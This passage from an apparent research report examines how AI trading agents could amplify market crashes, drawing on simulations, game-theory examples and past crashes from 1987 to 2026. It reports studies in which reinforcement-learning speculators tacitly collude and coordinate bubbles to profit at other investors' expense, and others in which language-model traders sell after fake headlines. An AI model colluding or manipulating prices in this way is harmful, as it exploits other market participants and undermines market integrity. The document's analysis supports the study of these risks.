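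This result is compatible with the twelve navigation apps becoming unstable together, because increasing the total number of agents in the simulated market does not increase their collective influence. The price changes by δ times net orders divided by the number of agents, where δ is the strength of price impact, so doubling the number of agents doubles the orders but leaves the price change the same. If AI agents make up a share s of the traders, each round multiplies the price gap by 1 − δsλ, ignoring the remainders. Raising s speeds up the correction at first, and the swings would grow only if δsλ exceeded 2. The experiment is good evidence about the effect of replacing random traders with AI agents, but it does not show what happens when AI agents bring more and more money into the same market.

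The benefit reversed when all agents read the same misleading commentary. Every round, eight comments claimed that the stated fair value was 25 to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower estimate. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and fair value rose to five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. The share of orders in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

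Much of the damage follows from the design. If a share is worth $120 and agents believe that this figure is 25 to 30% too high, they value it at $92 to $96. Agents who all believed the commentary would therefore keep the price about $26 too low, however many of them there were. A larger false claim would presumably have done more damage. The models often acted on the commentary even when they also had a usable signal of fair value, which is a more informative finding. Random traders did less harm because their mistakes canceled each other out.

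Newer models act on false news too. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that three language models from different companies each sold a whole position after one fake headline. The models did the same when shown the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena also simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010, without any false news. It deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% when 400 agents used a model that sells after price falls, because they all reacted to the price in the same way.

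### AI advisers that sell together

Kohli's simulation of AI wealth advisers separates shared views from shared selling rules. Each of several thousand clients has an adviser that trades 20 large American stocks. The underlying returns come from randomly chosen blocks of actual daily returns from 1990 to 2022, and the advisers' trades also move prices, following a square-root law. The advisers follow fixed equations and are not language models, so the simulation relies on measurements made elsewhere to set how alike the advisers are.

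An adviser's view of a stock combines a part that all AI providers share, a part specific to its provider, a part specific to the client, and the recent price trend. Half of the advisers cut their holdings when volatility passes a target, and 30% of advisers halve them after a client has lost 15% from the peak. Kohli calls these rules risk overlays because they operate on top of the adviser's view. Clients are also more likely to consult their advisers after large market moves, so ordinary trades bunch together then.

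The average correlation between two advisers' views, leaving out the price trend, is

ρ = (1 − h)·(c + (1 − c)·H)

where h is the share of the variation specific to each client, c is how far different providers agree, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H 0.66. Kohli sets c at 0.48, based on Ross and colleagues, and h at 0.4. The correlation is then 0.49, so the advisers are worth about 2.0 independent decision-makers, however many clients they serve. Spreading clients evenly over an unlimited number of providers would raise this only to 3.5.

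The figure of 2.0 is only as reliable as these inputs. Kohli gives no measurement for h, and the result is sensitive to it. The effective number would be about 6 if 80% of the variation were specific to each client, and 1.5 if only 20% were.

Kohli measures the danger as the five-day fall in the whole market, caused by the advisers' trades, that is exceeded only 1% of the time. This tail loss rose from 0.62% when AI advisers managed 1% of the market to 1.41% at a 5% share and 2.16% at 15%. Doubling the share raised it by nearly 40% on average, rather than doubling it, because under the square-root law price impact grows more slowly as trades get larger.

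The advisers' speed also mattered. Kohli compared them with traditional automated advisers that had identical views but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on different days for different clients. The AI advisers' tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those of the traditional advisers, depending on the AI advisers' market share. Each ratio comes from three runs and is imprecise. At a 5% share, the estimate was 1.82 ± 0.79, so the true ratio could be close to 1.

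Annual volatility rose only from 19.5% without AI advisers to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only overall volatility would have missed the larger tail losses.

Kohli attributes these losses to automation, meaning the overlays, immediate execution and bursts of client activity. But in most of the simulations, the losses don't seem to come from a strong spiral. In a test on 240 simulated economies with random settings, Kohli forecast tail losses from the size of the advisers' combined trades, market volatility and price impact. The forecast explained 56% of the variation in tail losses across economies held back for testing, and adding an estimate of the loop gain did not improve it. Even with linear price impact and overlays on every adviser, the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06, which would make a shock about 6% larger. The overlays thus seem to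 have done harm mainly by making many advisers sell in response to the same outside volatility, which enlarged the push in the recursion more than the gain. However, the model moves in daily steps, so it can't capture agents that react to one another within minutes.

Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers added to the market. In the table, the largest temporary effect is the most the advisers' trades lowered prices at any point in the episode.

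| Episode | Fall without AI advisers | Change in total fall at a 10% share | Largest temporary effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper | 5.6% |
| 2008 | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower | 6.0% |
| 2011 | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper | 3.4% |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 17.8% | Little change | 2.1% |

In the fast crash of 2020, the advisers deepened the fall by 8.58 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and began to buy back as volatility eased, before the market reached its lowest point. This made part of the fall happen earlier but did not deepen it overall, though a client who had to sell during the early phase would still have lost money.

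The replays treat all historical returns as outside shocks. But the real falls already included forced selling by the funds of the time, so the AI advisers respond to the effects of that selling as if they were news about companies. The replays also don't let other investors change their behavior. Some might have bought more when the advisers pushed prices lower, and others might have panicked. The contrast between fast and slow crashes is therefore more reliable than the figure of 858 basis points.

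### Why the studies seem to disagree about concentration

Ross and colleagues consider correlated behavior a central cause of systemic risk. In Kohli's simulation, however, tail losses did not rise, and if anything fell slightly, as views became more concentrated, from independent views to a single provider. When advisers held strong views and managed 5% of the market, the tail loss was 2.05% with independent views and 1.44% with one provider.

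One reason is that Ross and colleagues' market has only one stock. If all the agents think it is overpriced, they all sell and the whole market falls. Kohli's advisers choose among 20 stocks, so an adviser who dislikes one usually sells it to buy another. Shared views therefore move money between stocks but cause little net selling.

Shared views can even reduce the fall in the index, because of the square-root law. Suppose there are two stocks, and selling q units of a stock lowers its price by √q percent. If a rule makes advisers sell one unit of each, both prices fall by 1%, and so does the index. Now suppose the advisers also move three units from stock A to stock B because of a shared view. They sell a net four units of A, so its price falls by 2%, and buy a net two units of B, so its price rises by 1.4%. The index falls by only 0.3%, although the rule forces the same sales.

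Kohli tested this explanation by making price impact linear, so the cushioning could not occur. The estimated effect of concentration shrank from −0.34 to −0.10 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. But concentration still did not raise tail losses, which suggests the cushioning is not the main reason for the difference between the studies.

When Kohli's advisers acted more strongly on their views, large five-day movements of single stocks grew from 3.9% to 4.9%, while tail losses for the whole market stayed about the same. Some of the agents in Fayaz and colleagues' study crowded into one sector. In the two groups with the worst returns, every member held semiconductor stocks, and each group lost more than $17,000 on them. Their trades were not real and could not move prices, but similar real trades would have put all the pressure on a few companies' stocks.

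The studies agree that diversity among providers does not limit the damage when every provider's model relies on the same false information. When Kohli made every provider's advisers too pessimistic for five days, the market fell by 1.22% with today's provider shares and by 1.28% with ten equal providers. Concentration made little difference because all the advisers had received the same false signal, but it mattered a great deal when only one provider was affected. The market then fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, 0.67% if it served 40%, and 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers.

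Neither study supports relying on more providers to prevent a market-wide sell-off, but together they are weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Kohli's main setting for agreement between providers comes from Ross and colleagues, so an error in their estimate would carry over into the figure of 2.0. Kohli also finds that even fully independent views leave tail losses unchanged, which goes beyond what Ross and colleagues tested.

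It is still unclear whether ordinary shared views, without false news, can make AI agents leave the stock market together. Kohli's simulation largely rules this out by design, because its advisers mostly move money between stocks and make only small adjustments to a long-term plan. Ross and colleagues allow it, but their agents can trade only one stock. A better test would give language models many stocks and the option of holding cash, let their trades move prices, and compare populations of different models with copies of a single model. If the agents often moved into cash at the same time, concentration could affect the whole market.

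## Agents that anticipate the feedback

Most of the trading agents described so far treat price changes as news, even when their own trades caused them. An agent that knew its influence might trade more gently to avoid moving the price against itself, or it might move the price on purpose, as a performatively optimal trader would. An agent that anticipates the feedback can therefore weaken it or exploit it, depending on what the agent foresees and how other traders respond.

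### A learner that foresees nothing

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, without modelling why an action earns them. For each situation and action, the program stores a Q-value, its estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action. After acting, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the most it expects from then on. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

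Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), in *Trading against Algorithms*, put a Q-learner in a market with rational investors who understand exactly how it behaves. The learner can hold any position from one share short, a bet that the price will fall, to one share long. It keeps a Q-value for buying and another for selling, and updates both every period, because it knows that selling would have earned the opposite of buying. Its demand depends only on Q, the first value minus the second:

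new Q = (1 − α)·Q + 2α·(latest return)

With α = 0.1, a return of $2 raises Q from 0 to 0.4, and in the paper's main numerical example the learner then buys about 0.2 shares. Raising Q from 4 to 4.4 would add only 0.01 shares, because the learner would already hold almost the full share it is allowed.

Some of the return comes from the learner's own buying. Good news about dividends raises the price, the learner buys, and its buying raises the price again. It counts that extra rise as further evidence that buying pays. Let Π′ be the amount by which the price rises when Q rises by one. An extra dollar of return then raises Q by 2α, which raises the price by another 2αΠ′ dollars. This product is the loop gain, and it enters the formula for volatility in the same way as in the earlier examples:

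volatility = (volatility without the learner) / (1 − 2αΠ′)

The rational investors trade against the learner, but an equilibrium still exists only if the learning rate α stays below 1/(2Π′). As the gain approaches 1, the share becomes so volatile that the investors' demand stops responding to its price, and no finite price balances supply and demand.

In the numerical example, volatility is 1.5 without the learner. When the learner has 40% of the market's wealth, volatility peaks at about 5, which implies a gain of about 0.7. When the learner has 30%, the peak is less than half as high at the same learning rate. Volatility is highest when Q is near zero, where the learner has no strong preference and a small return changes its position most. The price moves also tend to reverse. Once the learner has pushed the price up, holding the share pays less, so Q falls and the learner gradually sells.

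In the basic version of the model, the learner loses money on average and the rational investors gain, because they can predict its trades. The result changes if most of the investors have other income that rises and falls with the share's dividends, because they then want to bet against the share as insurance. Their selling keeps the price low. The learner finds that buying is profitable, and its purchases in effect provide the insurance.

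In an example where 75% of the investors want to sell and 25% want to buy, the learner can profit by buying from the majority. The sellers get a better price, while the other buyers lose because they face a new competitor. The investors' average gain rises with the learner's share of the market, even though volatility rises too. Banerjee and Szydlowski conclude that blanket limits on algorithmic trading may be misguided. But if the two groups' needs roughly cancel out, the learner has little insurance to sell and loses money again.

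The welfare result depends on investors being able to wait out any price swing. None has a value-at-risk limit or a lender who can demand more margin, so extra volatility never forces anyone to sell. The model therefore shows that volatility is a poor measure of harm when investors are well funded, but it provides little evidence about markets where the learner's feedback could set off a spiral of forced selling.

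### Agents that foresee each other's selling

An agent may sell because it expects other agents to sell. Economists call agents' actions strategic complements when an action becomes more attractive as more agents take it. Suppose two banks own the same asset when bad news arrives. Each can hold or sell, and the table gives their losses in millions of dollars, with bank A's first.

| | Bank B holds | Bank B sells |
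|---|---|---|
| Bank A holds | 0, 0 | 10, 2 |
| Bank A sells | 2, 10 | 6, 6 |

If B holds, A should hold too, and loses nothing. If B sells, A loses $10 million by holding and $6 million by selling, so it should sell. The same is true for B. The game has two equilibria, one where both hold and one where both sell, and both banks prefer the first. But if a bank thinks the other will sell with probability p, holding costs it 10p on average and selling costs 2(1 − p) + 6p, so it should sell when p is above one third, even if it believes the asset is sound.

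The larger the shock, the lower the probability of the other bank selling at which a bank does better to sell too. If the only bank to hold loses L instead of 10, this critical probability is 2/(L − 4). When L is 24, selling is better once the chance that the other bank will sell exceeds 10%. When L is 5, holding is best whatever the other bank does.

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI will make financial crises faster and more severe, but may calm the market in ordinary times. They treat AI systems as agents that pursue a set goal and are good at working out the best response to one another. After a mild shock, such agents quickly conclude that the others will hold, so they hold or buy, which stops the price from falling far. After a severe shock, they conclude just as quickly that the others will sell. Each then tries to sell first, because the last to sell may go bankrupt.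 A crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

They study this with a global game, a model in which each player has a slightly different estimate of how bad the shock is. These differences can leave only one equilibrium. In the two-bank example, a bank whose estimate sits exactly at the switching point has no idea whether the other bank's estimate is higher or lower, so it puts p at one half. Setting 2/(L − 4) to one half gives L = 8. Both banks hold when L is below 8 and sell when it is above. (This requires that some shocks be bad enough to make a bank sell even if the other holds.)

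Human traders who judge the shock less precisely would switch from holding to selling at different points, perhaps some at 6 and others at 12, so their selling would be spread over a range of shocks. Agents with accurate estimates would all switch close to 8, so their selling would jump at a cut-off, just as the road jams when the forecast is at or below one half. Observers would learn little from years of calm about where the cut-off was, because the agents would have held through every shock below it.

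Faster selling can help one bank, but not both. Suppose that when both sell, the faster one loses $4 million and the slower one $8 million. Each has a reason to buy a quicker system, but if both do, they still lose $12 million between them. They also sell sooner, which leaves a central bank less time to act. A credible promise to limit a bank's loss from holding while the other sells to $5 million would make holding the best choice for both, but only if the agents learned of it before they sold.

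Danielsson and Uthemann's argument is theoretical and depends on how well the agents predict one another. Similarity could even help, because two copies of the same model that know they are copies can be nearly certain they will choose alike. Both would then compare losing nothing by holding with losing $6 million by selling. Agents from different firms usually can't be that sure about each other.

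### Agents that plan

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who destabilize prices must lose money on average, because they would have to buy high and sell low. These losses would drive them out of the market. But in 1990, Bradford De Long and three co-authors showed that speculators can profit from destabilizing a price if there are positive-feedback investors, who buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. A speculator can buy first, wait for these investors to push the price up further, and then sell to them.

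Suppose a share is worth $100 and the price rises by $1 for each unit that traders hold above the normal amount. In each round, feedback investors hold enough units to keep the price above $100 by a fraction g of the previous round's excess. A group of speculators buys ten units, waits one round and sells.

| Round | Speculators | Price, g = 0.8 | Price, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 10 units | $110.00 | $110.00 |
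| 2 | Wait | $118.00 | $115.00 |
| 3 | Sell 10 units | $114.40 | $107.50 |
| 4 | Do nothing | $111.52 | $103.75 |

At g = 0.8, the speculators buy at $110 and sell at $114.40, for a profit of $44. The feedback investors eventually lose $144, of which the other $100 goes to the traders who sold to them at high prices and bought back later. At g = 0.5, the speculators lose $25. With one purchase and one sale, they can't profit at that gain however long they wait, although trading in several small steps would lower the gain they need to profit.

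Both markets are stable by the usual test because g is below 1, and a developer who tested them with agents that never plan would find nothing wrong. But at g = 0.8, an agent that looks two rounds ahead has a reason to keep adding new pushes.

Speculators acting together must agree on when to buy and sell. Human traders normally need to communicate to do that, and regulators look for evidence of that communication. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learners could coordinate without communicating. Their simulated speculators had private information about a share's value. If they compete, they trade aggressively on that information and reduce one another's profits, so they would earn more by trading less as a cartel.

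The Q-learners earned more than competition would have allowed when the market had little random trading and when it had a lot, though not in between. With little random trading, the agents learned a price-trigger strategy, which Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls "artificial intelligence". Each agent avoided trading aggressively as long as the price stayed within a limit, and a price beyond it set off a period of aggressive trading that punished everyone. Goldstein calls the mechanism under heavy random trading "artificial stupidity". An aggressive trade sometimes lost money through bad luck, so the algorithm lowered its Q-value for trading aggressively and rarely tried it again, even though aggressive trading would have been profitable on average.

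These agents reacted only to past outcomes. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a second project by the same three economists, adds planning modules that let an agent anticipate how its current trades will change the situations it faces later. The market contains a few informed speculators, positive-feedback investors, and arbitrageurs who can trade against a mispricing only to a limited extent.

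Coordinating on a bubble is harder than agreeing to trade less. Once the price is far above the share's value, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others do, even if the plan suited everyone at the start. Dou calls this time inconsistency. Punishment is also weak if someone breaks the plan before a large bubble has formed, because the others have little profit to take away.

The trained agents overcame both problems without communicating. When the share's underlying value rose, they bought together and pushed the price past it. They then sold together until the price returned to the underlying value, and profited at the feedback investors' expense. They could also do the reverse, starting by pushing the price too low. Goldstein reports that the Q-learners without planning did not follow this pattern. The planners used a more complicated version of the price trigger because they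 had to keep one another cooperating during both the rise and the fall.

The speculators settled on this behavior when feedback trading was strong, as the invented market would suggest. Their trades enter the recursion as pushes rather than as part of the gain, but the gain determines whether those pushes are profitable. Another paper by the same group, presented at the Association of Financial Economists' session *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026), found that AI arbitrageurs sometimes acted together to correct a mispricing that none would have corrected alone, and sometimes rode the bubble and then exited. Which behavior dominated depended on the market.

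Goldstein thinks that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because the algorithms have no information about whether they are in a laboratory. This is a fair point about the algorithms, but the market in the experiments is still a simplified model. Real trend followers can run out of money or change their rules after enough losses, which would lower the gain the scheme needs. The agents also learned by repeating the same kind of market many times, and a real market might not stay the same long enough for that. Nobody can yet use trading records to check whether the results carry over because, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which firms use which algorithms.

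### When foresight makes agents trade less

An agent that accounts for its own price impact trades less, as the five share buyers did at their Nash equilibrium, and how much less depends on its size. In the first section's market, 110 identical agents sell after a fall, and the loop gain is 1.1. If each agent expects a fall of f to be followed by another fall of f, selling x units avoids a loss of fx but costs x²/2 for changing its position. The agent then does best to sell f units, each of which lowers the price by 0.01.

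If the agent also counts the effect of its own sales, it expects selling x units to lower the price it receives by 0.01x per unit, or 0.01x² in total. Its best choice is then to sell f/1.02 units, about 2% fewer than before. If all 110 agents do this, the gain falls from 1.1 to 1.08, which is still above 1, so the selling keeps growing. Each agent accounts correctly for its own effect on the price, but the other 109 cause most of the fall.

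If one firm ran all 110 agents and counted their combined impact, it would sell much less, and the gain would be 1.1/3.2, or about 0.34. Knowing about this impact has a large effect when a single owner controls the agents, but almost none in a market of small independent ones. People who worry about shared models usually leave out this argument for concentration, though it applies only if the owner counts the combined impact of all its agents. A model provider whose thousands of customers each run their own copy doesn't do this.

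Agents can also learn from past bubbles to steady a market. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy* (2023), reinforcement-learning traders suppressed bubbles better when a larger share of their training scenarios had contained one. However, the bubbles in that study ended at a time limit set by a regulator, so the traders never faced a crash caused by a shortage of buyers.

Trading less can also weaken the market. The colluding speculators in Dou and colleagues' simulations traded less on what they knew, which made prices less informative and the market less liquid. When informed traders hold back, they can therefore strengthen the feedback in other traders' value-at-risk spirals. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes work in which widespread use of learning traders could make the market less stable even though each trader's reward included its own price impact.

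Whether an agent uses its influence or restrains it depends mainly on what other traders do after it moves the price. If they trade against the move, as the rational investors do against the Q-learner, the agent has to buy high and sell low, so an agent that foresees this trades gently. If they chase the move, the agent can sell to them at a profit, so one that foresees this pushes the price. The agent must also be large enough to move the price, or able to coordinate with others. A single owner of 110 selling agents restrains them because of its size, and that size would also let it carry out the ten-unit scheme alone.

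The developer's choice of reward also matters. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) models a dealer who controls how easily others can trade and a trader who chooses how much to buy or sell. Both learn by simple rules, such as adjusting their behavior in whichever direction raises their wealth. Without planning or agreement, they end up keeping the price above the asset's underlying value. Their wealth includes their holdings at the current market price, so a higher price makes both of them richer on paper. Rewarding agents only for cash they have received would remove that motive, but they could still gain by trading against feedback investors, since the $44 that the speculators made that way was in cash.

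## Past crashes and the present scale of AI trading

Simulations can't establish how strong the feedback is in a real market, because researchers choose how much money the simulated traders control and how far their orders move the price. Past crashes are better evidence, because investigators later worked out who had sold, how much and under which rule. But each crash had other possible causes, which are hard to separate from the feedback.

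### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 22.6%. Much of the blame went to portfolio insurance, a formula for limiting a client's losses by selling shares as prices fall. It imitates a put option, which is the right to sell a share at a fixed price. In an example from Danielsson's slides, where the fixed price is $90, the investor must have sold 14% of a holding when the share price is $100, 47% when it has dropped to about $90, and all of it if the price goes far lower.

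Danielsson applies the same outside shocks to two versions of this market, one in which the insurers' selling affects prices and one in which it doesn't. Over the first seven of ten steps, the two prices never differ by more than $6. At the eighth, the share costs $82.10 without feedback and $52.60 with it, and at the tenth, $84.20 and $24.80. The size of the crash depends on the assumed price impact. The long calm before the crash is more instructive, because an observer would have had little warning.

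In the real market, formal portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of shares, about 3% of the market's value, according to Danielsson. Share prices fell by 10% between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold $12 billion of shares over those three days, but they sold only $4 billion, so they began Monday with about $8 billion still to sell.

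These figures allow a rough estimate of the loop gain κ. If $60–90 billion was 3% of the market, the whole market was worth $2–3 trillion, and the $12 billion that a 10% fall required insurers to sell was about 0.5% of it. Each 1% fall therefore required them to sell about 0.05% of the market. κ would have reached 1 only if selling 1% of the market lowered prices by about 20%. The earlier examples of forced selling assumed a 2% drop, which would make κ about 0.1 and the total fall only about a tenth larger than the original shock.

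The insurers' sales thus look too small to have caused the crash through ordinary price impact. In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990), Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland offered an explanation of how they could still have caused it. Other investors didn't know how much of the selling was mechanical. If they took it as a sign that the sellers had bad news, they would have lowered their own estimates of the shares' value instead of buying at the lower prices. In the model, the same sales lower prices much less when everyone knows that they follow a formula.

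The main objection to blaming portfolio insurance is that markets crashed almost everywhere. In *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), Richard Roll found that 19 of 23 national stock markets lost more than 20% that month. Portfolio insurance was mostly an American practice, yet the American fall was among the smallest. American selling could have frightened investors abroad, since Asian and European markets opened on Monday after Wall Street's 10% fall the week before. Still, markets cannot all have needed insurance formulas to fall this far. The formulas probably sped up the American crash, but the evidence that they were its main cause is weak.

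### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Many quantitative equity funds suffered record losses in the week of 6 August 2007, although the S&P 500 index of American shares ended the week slightly higher. These funds use statistical models to choose shares, buying those they expect to do well and betting against a similar value of others. A Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30% of its value in a week and received $3 billion of new capital.

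Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo had no records of what the funds held, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2011) they calculated how typical strategies would have performed. One simple strategy bought shares that had just lagged the market and bet against those that had just beaten it. It lost about 7% from Tuesday to Thursday and regained about 6% on Friday. A fund following this strategy with $4 of purchases and $4 of opposing bets for every dollar of its capital would have lost more than a quarter of that capital by Thursday evening.

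Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund sold its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its trades moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio, and those funds had to reduce their positions too. The quick recovery supports this explanation, because price moves caused by bad news about the companies would not have reversed by Friday. The explanation is still an inference, and nobody knows the total value of the forced trades.

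Their data also suggest a second cause. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time, seem to have withdrawn some of their capital from 8 August. Each sale would then have moved prices further, so losses could have grown even if the funds had not sold any faster. In the loop gain, this withdrawal raises the price impact I, while forced selling by similar funds raises the share s that is under the rule. Both causes probably contributed, but their effects are hard to separate in the data.

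A supervisor who watched only the S&P 500 would have missed the episode. It resembles Kohli's simulation of AI advisers, in which shared views moved individual stocks much more than the index.

### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped to about 9% below the previous day's close and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. That September, the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The report centers on a large fund that wanted to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund used a program set to sell 9% as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

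This rule creates a loop through trading volume. Suppose other traders resell each contract k times within a minute of the program's sale. Each contract the program sells then adds 1 + k contracts to that minute's volume, which leads the program to sell 0.09(1 + k) contracts in the next minute. When k is about 10, each contract sold leads the program to sell one more.

Volume did become a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. They were mostly passing contracts among themselves. Not all of those contracts came from the fund, so these figures don't give the program's gain. The exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Such a fast recovery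 is hard to explain if the fall was a response to news.

CME, the company that runs the exchange, disputed the regulators' emphasis on one seller, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with misleading others about demand by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and argued that these orders had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but his plea did not establish how much of the fall his orders had caused.

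High-frequency traders don't seem to have started the flash crash of May 6, 2010. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues compared trading records for that day with those for the previous three and found that these traders behaved much as usual while prices fell. That behavior was harmless on ordinary days, but it meant that they could not absorb an unusually large seller.

### Volatility funds in 2018 and leveraged funds in 2026

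Some investment funds promise a fixed multiple m of a market's daily return. Suppose a fund with $100 million promises twice the return on a group of shares, so it holds $200 million of them. If the shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $180 million and the fund's own assets fall to $80 million. It now needs only $160 million of shares, so it must sell $20 million before the next day. In general, when the price changes by a fraction x, the fund must trade m(m − 1)x times its initial assets, buying if the price rose and selling if it fell.

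m(m − 1) is 2 both for a fund that promises twice the return (m = 2) and for an inverse fund, which promises the opposite of the return (m = −1). Both funds sell after a fall and buy after a rise, although one gains when the price rises and the other loses. Traders with opposite views can therefore add to the same feedback.

On 5 February 2018, a feedback loop formed in the market for volatility. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing, and traders can bet on it through futures. Inverse funds, which bet on calm, and funds that promised twice the VIX's rise both had to buy these futures when the VIX rose. They did most of this buying near the end of the day, and their rules were public, so other traders could buy first. The S&P 500 fell by about 4% that day, while the VIX rose from 17 to 37. One inverse product shrank from $1.9 billion to $63 million.

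*The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), by Vladyslav Sushko and Grant Turner, attributes much of the late jump in the VIX to these products. It was written for the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks. Share prices had started falling the previous Friday, when American wage figures raised fears of inflation and higher interest rates, so the initial push came from outside the market. The case for feedback is much stronger for VIX futures than for shares.

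Similar rules were still amplifying price falls in 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record*, published on 26 November 2026, cites recent volatility in South Korea as evidence that leveraged exchange-traded funds can deepen a fall in share prices. It also describes a sharp fall in AI companies' shares after the American midterm elections, which some hedge funds amplified by reducing their borrowing. In both cases, the effects on other markets were limited.

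### Fixed rules and learning agents

The insurance formulas, the fund's program in 2010 and the volatility products all followed fixed rules and did not learn. The quantitative funds of 2007 did use statistical models fitted to past data, but they sold because of losses and limits on borrowing, not because a model had learned to sell. We can therefore learn about action loops from these crashes, but almost nothing about retraining loops or about agents that plan to profit from other traders' reactions.

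Much of the danger carries over to AI agents because it doesn't depend on how a seller decides. An agent that must sell $1 billion of shares needs the same buyers as a formula that must sell the same amount. Many agents may also operate under fixed risk overlays like those in Kohli's simulation. Kohli compares AI wealth advisers to a combination of the earlier cases. They could share a formula, as the insurers did in 1987, and hold similar positions, as the funds did in 2007. They could also sell automatically when volatility rises, as funds with up to $2 trillion under some form of volatility management already do.

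Learning agents would be harder to assess in advance. Anyone who knew the insurance formulas could calculate that a 10% fall called for $12 billion of sales, and the rules of the 2018 volatility products were public. A language model has no such formula, so researchers have to test how it responds to a falling price, and they may need to repeat the tests for each new version.

Speed could make the outcome better or worse. Portfolio insurers in 1987 still had two thirds of their required sales to make on the following Monday. Agents that traded at once would have had no such backlog, but they would have sold three times as much during the first three days, which might have caused the crash that week instead.

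### How much AI agents trade now

The most detailed figures on financial firms' use of AI agents come from a survey that two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published on 26 October 2026. The table shows how much freedom firms gave their agents, as reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A firm can appear in several rows.

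| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that remain under human control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The 46% does not measure trading, since acting within restrictions can mean answering a customer or checking a document. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that AI trading without human involvement remains limited. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on a Financial Times report, says that fewer than one firm in ten expected its agents to execute trades within the next year. It adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own.

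Only about 100 British-regulated firms completed the full survey, and they described their own practices. The survey also counts firms rather than money, so the broadly autonomous agents at 2% of firms could affect prices far more than that share suggests if one of those firms is a very large trader, or might not affect them at all if the firms are all small.

Firms depend on a few suppliers even where people still make the trading decisions. The same Chinese article reports that outside companies supplied 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported for cloud services and computing power. Only 24% of firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. A faulty update could therefore disrupt many firms at once, but this would become a feedback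 loop only if firms also reacted to the resulting price changes.

Figures for private investors are less informative. Kohli cites a March 2026 Investing.com survey of 938 American investors, in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% for help with portfolio decisions. The survey doesn't clearly separate asking a chatbot about a share from letting an agent buy it. Chatbot advice can still move many people's money in the same direction, but a person has to act on it, which slows the loop.

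These surveys don't measure the share of trading volume that comes from AI agents, the money those agents control or the number of private accounts they operate. Researchers can't get these figures from trading records because they don't know which firms use which algorithms. Estimates also depend on what counts as an AI agent. Conventional programs already place a large share of orders in major stock markets, and some of them use machine learning. An estimate that included all these programs would be much larger than one limited to language models that choose their own trades.

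Without such figures, nobody can calculate the loop gain for AI agents, because the gain depends on the share of the market that follows their selling rules. In Kohli's simulation, the advisers' tail loss more than tripled as their share of the market rose from 1% to 15%. The real share could be below or within that range.

The same gap makes it hard to check any claim that AI agents caused a particular price move. Checking one would require records of which orders came from agents, and evidence that the agents were reacting to price changes rather than to the same news as everyone else. A fall in AI companies' share prices is not evidence that AI agents were selling. The Bank of England attributed the fall after the midterm elections to investors reassessing AI investment and hedge funds reducing their borrowing.

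### Official assessments from October 2025 to November 2026

Officials' warnings became more specific over this period, but their view of AI's actual use in markets changed little. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. Les Commons of MNI reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall mentioned herding and closer links between important markets as possible future risks. Hall also said the Bank should keep asking whether it had missed something.

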